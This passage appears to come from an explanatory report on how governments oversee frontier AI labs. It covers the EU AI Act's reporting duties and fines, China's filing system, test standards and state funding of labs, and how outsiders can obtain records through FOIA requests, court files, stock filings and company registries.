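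The Act sets out these duties in a few lines each, and a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 fills in the detail. A signatory writes a framework for managing the risks of its models. It also sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the day it goes on the market, with up to 15 working days' grace in some cases if it provides an interim report. The code usually expects outside evaluators to examine the model as well. It also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report:

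| Serious incident | Deadline after the lab learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A power cut must be reported sooner than a death, likely because an attack on infrastructure can spread while officials wait, whereas it may take a while to establish that a model contributed to a death.

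Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A lab that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions from the AI Office about how it does so.

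### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could advise labs about these duties but not punish them. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents and information from a lab. If these don't provide enough information to judge whether the lab complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The lab must then provide access, which can include the source code, whereas AISI has no comparable right.

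After that the Commission can ask the lab to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a lab to reduce a risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act calls these measures "requests", but they differ from the White House's requests because the legal grounds are public, a lab that ignores one can be fined, and the lab can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

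The maximum fine is 3% of the lab's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. A start-up with €50 million could in theory owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate. A lab can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

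The Commission has sent information requests since August 2026. Under the Act, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the possible fines for a false answer. A request isn't a finding that the lab has broken the law, and the lab can keep selling its models and launch new ones while it prepares its reply.

A lab does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. It notifies the Commission when it expects to cross the threshold and, if it has signed the code, sends a report by launch day, but the Act does not require it to wait for an answer to either. If the AI Office reads the report and does not respond, its silence has no legal meaning, like the ministry's silence in the case of Alder. The Commission's real control comes after release, when it can restrict a model that is already in use.

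A cautious lab might still delay a launch until the AI Office seemed satisfied, because a recall would hurt the lab far more than waiting a few weeks. De facto licensing could therefore develop in the EU too.

### Access to Mythos

An agreement on the Commission's access to Anthropic's Mythos dates from June 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission couldn't yet compel Anthropic to provide access, so it needed the company's consent, as AISI does. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic also needed a US licence to give Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The agreement doesn't by itself show that the Commission tested the model.

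The Commission has been in a stronger position since August, but the Act governs only models that a provider places on the EU market. If a lab offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, it can argue that the Act doesn't apply. The Commission can demand access to a model that millions of Europeans use, but perhaps not to a more dangerous one that the lab keeps off the EU market. For that model, it would have to rely on the lab to grant access voluntarily, as the British government does.

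### Which documents are confidential by law

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and anyone else who applies the Act to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they receive. It also protects investigations and national security.

| Document | Public or confidential |
|---|---|
| British memoranda with the three labs | Published |
| AISI's test results | AISI publishes some; no AI statute governs the rest |
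| Notification to the Commission | Article 78 protects the confidential parts; the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk |
| Technical documentation and the code's model reports | Article 78 protects the confidential parts; the code calls for a public summary in some cases |
| Incident reports | Article 78 protects the confidential parts |
| Answers to information requests | Article 78 protects the confidential parts |
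| Summary of the content used for training | The lab must publish it |

Article 78 protects information rather than whole documents, so a report isn't automatically secret in full. The EU's access-to-documents rules determine how much of it an outsider can obtain. The duty of confidentiality falls on the officials who receive the information, so a lab can usually publish its own model report.

In Britain, when AISI says nothing about a particular test, the reason may be a promise to the lab, security classification, or the ministers' rule against running commentary. Only the first two would normally stop a minister from answering the question the MP asked in January.

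## How does the Chinese state fund and approve its AI developers?

In mainland China, unlike in Britain, the EU and the United States, a company needs a filing number from the government before it can offer a generative AI service to the public. The filing system is fairly well documented because officials publish the rules, the test standard and lists of successful applicants. State bodies also invest in the labs, and officials have reportedly told some labs which chips to avoid and where their staff should not travel. Much of the evidence for these instructions comes from anonymous sources.

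### Which services need a filing

Interim measures that took effect on August 15, 2023 require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its service if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies. In practice the requirement covers chatbots and image generators that anyone can use, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. In 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

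A Chinese lab can train a model of any size and use it internally without a filing number, because Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 explain in *平衡与发展* (2023) that officials made this exemption explicit after comments on an earlier draft, and that it greatly reduced the burden on developers. By contrast, the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order began with the training run.

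The exemption has limits for a lab that hopes to launch a product later, because the security assessment also covers training data. Research itself may face rules too. In August 2025, the industry ministry and other departments proposed an ethics review for AI projects, with a second review by experts for research on systems that steer public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

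### From application to filing number

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes the procedure in six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, including its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model itself, writes a report and sets up test accounts.
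4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the model or the documents and resubmits. If it passes, the office sends the file to the CAC.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review, then either issues a number or makes the company start again.

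Companies must supply accounts both with and without the extra filters that screen a model's answers, so officials can see how much of the model's good behaviour depends on the filters.

Provincial offices may not all work the same way. Some of Bit Wise's sources said these offices ran their own tests, while others said they only forwarded documents. Some lawyers also said the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations, which Bit Wise could not identify.

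A company whose app only calls a model with an existing filing needs a simpler registration with the local office, without a security assessment report. But a company that adapts another developer's model may need a full filing. Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company got one in 2025 for a car assistant that uses ByteDance's technology. The city of Beijing recommended the model, and several national authorities reviewed it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

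The process usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average there to two months by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that Apple completed the filing for its iPhone AI service on July 8, 2026, under a number containing the digits 20250616. If those digits are the date officials opened the file, Apple waited more than a year.

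### What the tests screen for

The main test standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025. It is formally only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing and testing, so a company would be unwise to ignore it. It lists 31 types of risk in training data and answers. The first eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography. Nine more cover discrimination, and the others include trade secrets, privacy, copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

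A company writes at least 2,000 questions to test what its model generates, including at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. It then draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random and has people check the model's answers, and draws at least 1,000 at random for automated tools to check. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

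Two more sets test refusals, one with at least 500 questions the model should refuse and the other with at least 500 it should answer. A tester samples at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

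The standard also bars companies from training on data from a website or dataset if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". In a note, the editor of the English translation doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

Unlike the tests at CAISI and AISI, the Chinese standard concerns the content a model generates. None of its 31 categories measures hacking ability, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking. This emphasis is deliberate, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of China's first three sets of AI rules. The rules also cover matters such as price discrimination and the rights of workers managed by algorithms.

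The companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the test, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only register their security assessments with local offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise, who quotes both, found evidence for each view because there are two procedures. The older one, for registering algorithms, is largely a formality, while the filing for large models can involve several rounds of testing and retraining.

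For a public chatbot, Sheehan's description fits better. Alder, the hypothetical lab that launched its model without hearing from the ministry, could not legally do the same in China. The CAC can take down services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The first stage of a 2026 CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), though that total includes products that broke rules other than the filing requirement.

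This approval covers only services in mainland China, so a company can launch abroad while it waits. Under the standard, companies are supposed to reassess a model themselves after an important update, and ChinaTalk notes that new versions generally don't appear in the registry. A filing number from 2023 therefore doesn't prove that officials tested the model that runs the service today. The rules regulate services, so it is less clear how they apply to a lab that only publishes a model's weights for download.

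### What the lists show

The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed a filing. Apps must display the name and number of the model they use. Test results and the names of companies that have not passed stay private. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can keep adjusting its model and trying again, perhaps for a long time.

| End of | National filings | Local registrations |
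|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the August totals from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Cui (2025) gives the first two filing totals. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figure of 105 registrations at the end of 2024 is the 2025 total minus that year's 330 new registrations.

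These totals count registered services, not frontier models. One company can register several services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) states that the totals equal neither the number of models nor the number of companies. The lists also would not reveal a military project or a secret state programme to build human-level AI, since neither would offer a service to the public.

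### Rules for human-like services

Separate rules on AI services that imitate a human personality, such as virtual companions, took effect on July 15, 2026. Chambers reports that these services must undergo a security assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, and that app stores must check their compliance before listing them. A December 2025 draft also required providers to watch for emotional dependence and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

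The rules had an effect before they came into force. In July the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents. The filings for September and October included one human-like service. The rules add to the controls on finished products. A lab can still train a model with a convincing personality if it doesn't offer the model to the public.

### National and municipal money

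State-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. The figures come from the data company PitchBook, as reported by Fortune and then by the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos in *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). They don't show how much the state paid or what it got in return.

DeepSeek long refused outside investors and relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2026, it sought outside investment to pay for computing power and better employee benefits. In May, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) relayed reports that the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, worth $8.8 billion, would lead the funding round, though the terms were not final. In June, *How DeepSeek’s landmark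 funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had decided to lead the round himself, which secured his control.

DeepSeek never announced that round. The best public evidence of its price is a July stock exchange filing in which Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. That implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, or roughly US$50 billion. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, which gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.

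DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports, based on details it obtained, that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Company records list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, alongside private companies such as Tencent, as investors in the partnership DeepSeek used to raise the money (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*). The two operators sell cloud computing, so they also had a commercial reason to invest. The records don't show whether either can vote on DeepSeek's decisions, and in a limited partnership the managing partner usually does the voting.

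Zhipu has had state money for longer. It grew out of a research group at Tsinghua, a public university, in 2019. In 2025, state-owned investors announced about 2.8 billion yuan for the company, including 1 billion from Hangzhou and 1 billion from Shanghai. Its 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan, according to the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing, or about a third of the amount from Hangzhou. Cities usually expect something in return, such as a local office or jobs. Zhipu has depended less on them since the listing. In July 2026 it raised about HK$31.4 billion from new shares, according to Merits & Tree. That is roughly ten times what state-owned investors announced in 2025, although state investors may have bought some of the new shares too.

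Stock-listing documents can show state investors. The 2021 prospectus of SenseTime, which makes image-recognition systems and language models, listed the state-backed Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund and an investment company of Shanghai's Xuhui district among the investors that had agreed in advance to buy shares.

### State laboratories and vouchers

The state also funds laboratories that train their own models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government, built the Wu Dao models. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who led that work, is also a founder of Zhipu. This makes it hard to separate the private lab's early work from public research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory makes the InternLM models and has published tests for dangerous capabilities, which the filing process doesn't require.

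Vouchers give smaller sums to many companies. In 2026 Shanghai offered separate vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models, and buying training data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Applicants must operate in the city and buy from unrelated suppliers, which prevents a corporate group from collecting subsidies for buying from its own companies. The notice doesn't show which labs received money.

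### Small stakes and party committees

A special-management stake, often called a golden share, is a holding of about 1% that gives its owner rights far beyond its size. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund the CAC had helped set up, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The Financial Times later reported that the subsidiary's charter gave this director a vote on strategy, mergers and senior appointments, and a role in controlling content. TikTok, ByteDance's international video app, replied that the stake was needed for a Chinese news licence and did not affect operations outside China.

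In January 2023, a similar investor bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary that dealt with online media. Alibaba's Qwen models come from a different part of the group.

The rights at ByteDance are formally broad, since a director who votes on strategy could object to an AI project. But the publicly documented purpose of these stakes is to control news and video. The stakes are not evidence that the state has told ByteDance how to train its Doubao models.

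Party committees are far more common than golden shares. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to support the organisation's activities. In a private company, the committee has no automatic right to choose executives or overrule the board, so its influence depends on who belongs to it. According to a 2020 US government court filing, ByteDance's party secretary was also its editor-in-chief, so he could apply party policy to content through his ordinary job. This is reasonable evidence of political influence over what ByteDance publishes, though the US government was trying to ban TikTok at the time.

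### Limits on staff, deals and chips

Officials have reportedly restricted some researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. That March, other outlets, also citing unnamed sources, reported that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports and that provincial officials were screening potential investors. DeepSeek did not comment. The passport reports are weaker evidence of a government order than the Journal's report, because an employer might hold passports to protect its own secrets.

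There is better evidence of state control over foreign deals. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, publicly prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Meta said the deal complied fully with the law. Manus builds AI agents on other companies' models and is not a frontier lab, but the decision shows Chinese founders that moving abroad may not be enough to escape Beijing's control. Jawa Pos reported that the main economic authority also began requiring strategic AI companies that month to get approval before accepting American investment. No published rule confirms this requirement, so it is less certain than the Manus decision.

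The evidence on chips also comes mostly from anonymous sources. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia sells for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed, which suggests he took the report seriously, though he didn't say he had seen an order. In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had conditional approval to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Huang said he had no information about that.

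A chip restriction can affect a lab much earlier than the filing system does, because officials who refuse to approve a chip purchase can delay the training run without looking at the model.

### State direction or private initiative?

One interpretation is that the state directs the labs, choosing their goals and using money, party members and permits to hold them to those goals. Another is that founders decide what to build, while the state sets political limits and backs the labs that succeed.

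DeepSeek's history fits the second reading better. It released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025, more than a year before its first outside funding round, so state investors can't have funded R1 by buying shares. DeepSeek may have had other public support, such as cheap computing or tax relief, but Liang had his own money and chose the research programme himself.

Zhipu's founders came from publicly funded research, and several cities invested in the company before it had much revenue. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, alleging that it was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Neither the state's shares nor the American allegation proves that officials choose Zhipu's research projects. Alibaba, Tencent and other private investors had also put money into the company, and the competition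 between cities to invest looks more like local rivalry than a central plan.

ChinaTalk uses registry data to argue that private companies lead and that Chinese AI is a "free-for-all". The data support this for public products but are less useful for judging the whole field. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, the registry leaves out military and other non-public research, where the state probably has the largest role.

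The second reading describes the labs' origins better, but the state's influence has grown since. Founders who once needed only a filing number may now also need officials to accept their chip orders and foreign investors. DeepSeek's June funding round left Liang in control, but the October round brought in more state-backed shareholders. According to AsiaOne, the company has been preparing to list in Shanghai. If it lists, its prospectus would have to name its largest shareholders and disclose any special voting rights.

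## Which records can outsiders obtain?

Outsiders can look up some records in minutes, such as contract notices, court filings and stock-market documents. They have to request others, such as an agency's emails or test reports. Published records mostly give names, dates and sums. An agency's files are more likely to contain a decision about a model, but officials have more grounds for refusing to release them.

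| Record | Where to get it | Usual wait | What it can show | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency files | Request to the agency | A month by law, often much longer | Agreements, emails, test reports | Phone calls, anything exempt |
| US spending data | USAspending, a federal database | Weeks; about 90 days for the Pentagon | Money committed, direct recipients | Purchases through resellers, classified contracts |
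| US lobbying reports | Senate and House websites | Up to 20 days after each quarter | Spending, topics, agencies contacted | Officials' names, what anyone said |
| US ethics disclosures | Office of Government Ethics, or the official's agency | About a month after filing | Shares, outside income, waivers | Exact values, confidential forms |
| US securities filings | The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) database | Same day | Lawsuits, risks, large shareholders | Private companies, whatever the company considers minor |
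| US court files | The courts' paid database, or free copies on CourtListener | Usually same day | Sworn statements, internal emails | Sealed documents |
| Inspector-general and audit reports | The watchdogs' websites | Often a year or more | Whether officials followed the rules | Classified sections |
| British government files | Request to the department | 20 working days | Letters, briefings, ministers' messages | Anything exempt or deleted |
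| British ministers' meetings | Quarterly lists on the government's website | Three to six months | Who met whom, and when | The conversation |
| EU documents | Request to the Commission | 15 working days, or 30 if extended | Letters, meeting notes | Labs' trade secrets, open investigations |
| Chinese company records | Company registry, stock exchanges | Days to months | Shareholders, directors | Offshore owners, private agreements |

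### Requests to US agencies

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets almost anyone ask a US federal agency for documents it already has. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to grant the request, and ten calendar days to decide whether to speed up an urgent one. The act covers the Commerce Department, the Pentagon, the NSA and some White House offices, including the National Cyber Director's. It does not cover Congress, the courts, the president's closest advisers or private companies.

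A White House office now informally supervises CAISI, according to the Associated Press. If that office is outside the act, nobody can request its files, but CAISI still has to search its own copies of anything the two exchanged.

Agencies often miss the deadlines. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the White House's review framework. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by the group's lawyer, describes their responses over the next three weeks. The National Cyber Director's office replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The White House science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for it again in the body of an email. Neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau acknowledged the request.

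After a refusal, a requester normally has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, and can sue if the appeal fails. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first, as Protect Democracy did. It received a refusal twelve weeks after its original request.

A request for government records can take more than a year and still be refused. In May 2025 the Freedom of the Press Foundation requested a Justice Department memo on President Trump's acceptance of a jet from Qatar. The government estimated it would need over 600 days, and two nonprofits sued. The department refused to release the memo after nearly 18 months, according to Truthout's *DOJ Refuses to Release Memo Justifying Trump's $400 Million Jet*.

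A lawsuit can be useful even if the agency releases nothing, because the agency usually has to list and describe each document it withholds. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. Outsiders learned of the 28 messages to labs about trusted partners from the index in Protect Democracy's case. Bot Mutiny reports that one of the messages is a letter from the Commerce Department. It may be Lutnick's letter of June 26 about Mythos 5.

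Gaps in an index can also be informative. Protect Democracy also requested the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the group for sharing software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July. The index lists no document containing those terms, so either they were not in writing or the search missed them.

### Grounds for refusal

FOIA has nine exemptions. Four of them matter most for frontier AI:

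- **Classified information (Exemption 1).** Officials must have classified the record properly, but judges seldom overrule them on what would harm national security. A judge can read the document in private to check.
- **Other statutes (Exemption 3).** A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not, so another agency is usually a better place to ask about the NSA's model reviews. For the framework and the partner lists, the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act protects threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government, and a customer list does not obviously count as either.
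- **Trade secrets and confidential business information (Exemption 4).** This covers information that a lab normally keeps private, at least if officials promised to do the same. The agency usually consults the lab before releasing anything, and the lab can sue to prevent the release.
- **Internal deliberation (Exemption 5).** This covers drafts, legal advice and discussion before a decision. It generally doesn't cover the decision itself, so a memo approving a release should be easier to get than one recommending approval.

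The privilege for presidential communications, which falls under Exemption 5, is an exception because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. The Justice Department relied on it for the jet memo, and an unnamed White House official called this "standard procedure" for cabinet secretaries' advice to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). A commerce secretary's memo to Trump about a new model would probably get the same treatment.

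Agencies don't always succeed in withholding records about their AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tried to withhold much of the information in "data cards" about its own AI models, citing an exemption for law-enforcement methods. According to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*, a judge granted only part of the IRS's motion on October 14, 2026.

Sometimes an agency will neither confirm nor deny that the requested records exist. This is called a Glomar response, named after the Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The NSA could reply this way if someone asked whether it had designated Gemini 4 Argon as a covered frontier model.

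An agency that gives a Glomar response refuses to confirm or deny that records exist. This keeps their existence secret only if the agency gives the same answer when it has no records, so the response doesn't suggest that the records exist. A requester can overcome it by showing that the agency has officially acknowledged the records. A leak or a statement by the lab is normally not enough.

### Spending, lobbying and ethics records

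The federal spending database is the quickest way to check how much an agency has committed to a lab, but a search for the lab's name finds only direct deals. If an agency buys Claude through a cloud company, the entry lists the cloud company and may describe the purchase only as software. Main contractors must report many of their direct subcontracts, but not the subcontracts below those, and they might not count an ordinary software subscription as a subcontract.

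Other transaction agreements, the flexible deals that the Pentagon used with the labs in 2025, can be harder to trace. The Pentagon signs many of them through a consortium of companies, and the database entry may name only the consortium's manager. Finding no entry for a lab is therefore weak evidence that an agency doesn't use the lab's models. The database also doesn't include the text of agreements, so anyone who wants to read the clauses has to file a FOIA request.

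Lobbying reports might show that a lab lobbied the Commerce Department on export controls in a given quarter and roughly how much it spent, but not the names of the officials it lobbied. A chief executive who spends less than 20% of his working time lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so his calls to a cabinet secretary may leave no record.

Ethics disclosures are most useful alongside a timeline of government decisions. Senior officials must report most share trades within 45 days, so a reporter can compare the date an official sold shares in an AI company with the date of a decision that affected it.

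Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can also read the confidential forms that many part-time advisers file, and can interview staff. The Pentagon's inspector general could find out which matters the Army's technology reservists stayed out of. But inspectors general choose most of what they investigate, and a president can try to remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is less exposed to White House pressure, though agencies sometimes resist giving it documents.

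### Anthropic's stock-market filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public can first submit a confidential draft to the SEC. Anthropic did so in June 2026 and announced the public version, called an S-1, on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. A draft like OpenAI's becomes public at least 15 days before the company starts marketing its shares to investors.

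An S-1 carries more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. The best places to start looking for government involvement are the sections on legal proceedings, business risks and major shareholders, and the contracts attached as exhibits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. That makes it less likely that a foreign sovereign fund could direct Anthropic by buying ordinary shares.

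However, the company decides what is important enough to disclose. It must name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so a smaller state-backed investor may not appear. A testing agreement with CAISI might not appear either, because it involves no payment. Since its listing in November, Anthropic has also had to publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain major events within four business days.

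### Court files and Congress

Lawsuits can reveal records that no request would. The court record in the Pentagon dispute included emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, and Judge Lin said in July that the record had "gotten worse for the government", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

Court files also contain untested allegations. In its FOIA request, Protect Democracy wrote that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend two models "within ninety minutes", citing a customer's complaint. El-Mallawany's sworn declaration contains a version of the same claim. According to press accounts, officials set the 90-minute deadline in an informal demand, hours before the formal order arrived. A reader who found the claim in both court documents might think they confirmed each other.

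Congress can publish documents that outsiders would otherwise struggle to get. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released export licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that the records show the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 11. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which train large models.

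US export-control law generally keeps licence information confidential, so a FOIA request for the same records would probably have failed. The records prove that officials permitted the chip exports, but none of the chips had shipped as of May.

### Britain and the European Union

British departments must normally answer a request within 20 working days. They can refuse on grounds such as national security, commercial interests or unfinished policy, and for many of these they must weigh the public interest in disclosure. They can also refuse if finding the documents would take more than about 24 hours of work. Appeals are free and go first to the Information Commissioner, then to a tribunal. Requests about AISI now go to the Cabinet Office.

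In 2025, New Scientist magazine used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary. The magazine first asked for his full history on January 14. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records that the department withheld it on February 11. The full history would have included both personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025).

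That same day, the department received a narrower request for what Kyle had typed "in his capacity as the Secretary of State". It disclosed the records on March 11, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00120* (2025). Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on and what "quantum" means (City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*).

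The story is true, but the records only show a minister using a product and are not evidence of any dealings between him and OpenAI.

Reporters have tried the same approach in the United States. Law Street Media's *FOIA Requesters Probe Trump Administration AI Moves* describes a New York Times request to the Treasury for one employee's chats with any AI system. Such requests work only if someone keeps the chats, and British departments say they don't retain what civil servants type into Redbox, an internal chatbot, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025).

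The register of ministers' meetings is easier to use but less detailed. It might show that the AI minister met a lab a week before a launch and give the purpose in a few words, such as "to discuss AI safety".

EU citizens and residents can request documents from the European Commission under a 2001 regulation. If the Commission refuses, they can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue. The Commission normally consults a lab before releasing the lab's documents, and Article 78 of the AI Act protects the trade secrets in them. Requests for the Commission's own notes of a meeting with a lab are more likely to succeed than requests for the lab's model report. Commissioners and senior officials also publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists.

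### Chinese company records

China's national company registry lists a company's directors, registered capital and, for most private firms, its shareholders. The registry showed that China Mobile and China Telecom had joined the partnership behind DeepSeek's October funding round. Researchers often have to trace ownership through several companies to find the state body at the end, and they can't trace it past an offshore owner.

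A company planning to list in mainland China must first become a joint-stock company. The registry usually names only the founding shareholders of such companies, so it becomes less useful shortly before the prospectus appears. A prospectus is more detailed than a registry entry, and stock-exchange rules penalize false statements in it. Other companies' filings can also help. For example, a luggage maker's disclosure revealed the price of DeepSeek's shares.

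### A worked request

A researcher wants to know whether US officials cleared Claude Fable 5 before its launch on June 9, 2026. The model is a good subject because Anthropic has said that CAISI tested its safeguards, so Commerce could hardly claim to have no records on it. A narrow request might read:

> Please send me these records about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 from the Department of Commerce's standards institute (NIST), Bureau of Industry and Security, and Office of the Secretary: (1) the final version of any document reporting CAISI's tests of the model's safeguards between May 1 and July 1, 2026; (2) the agreement under which CAISI had access to Anthropic's models on June 9, 2026; (3) Secretary Lutnick's letters to Anthropic of June 12, June 26 and June 30, 2026, with their annexes; and (4) emails between CAISI director Chris Fall and Anthropic's staff from May 1 to June 9,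 2026 that mention the model's release. You may leave out instructions for bypassing the safeguards. Please release everything else that no exemption covers, and list what you withhold and why.

Protect Democracy's original requests, in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), were much wider. The group sought, for example, any records identifying companies that took part in, were invited to or were considered for the review, in any format, including voicemail. It cut its six categories to four in September. A wide request can turn up documents that nobody outside the agency knew about, but it also gives the agency a good excuse to delay.

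| Item | Parts Commerce would probably withhold | Likely ground | Second record |
|---|---|---|---|
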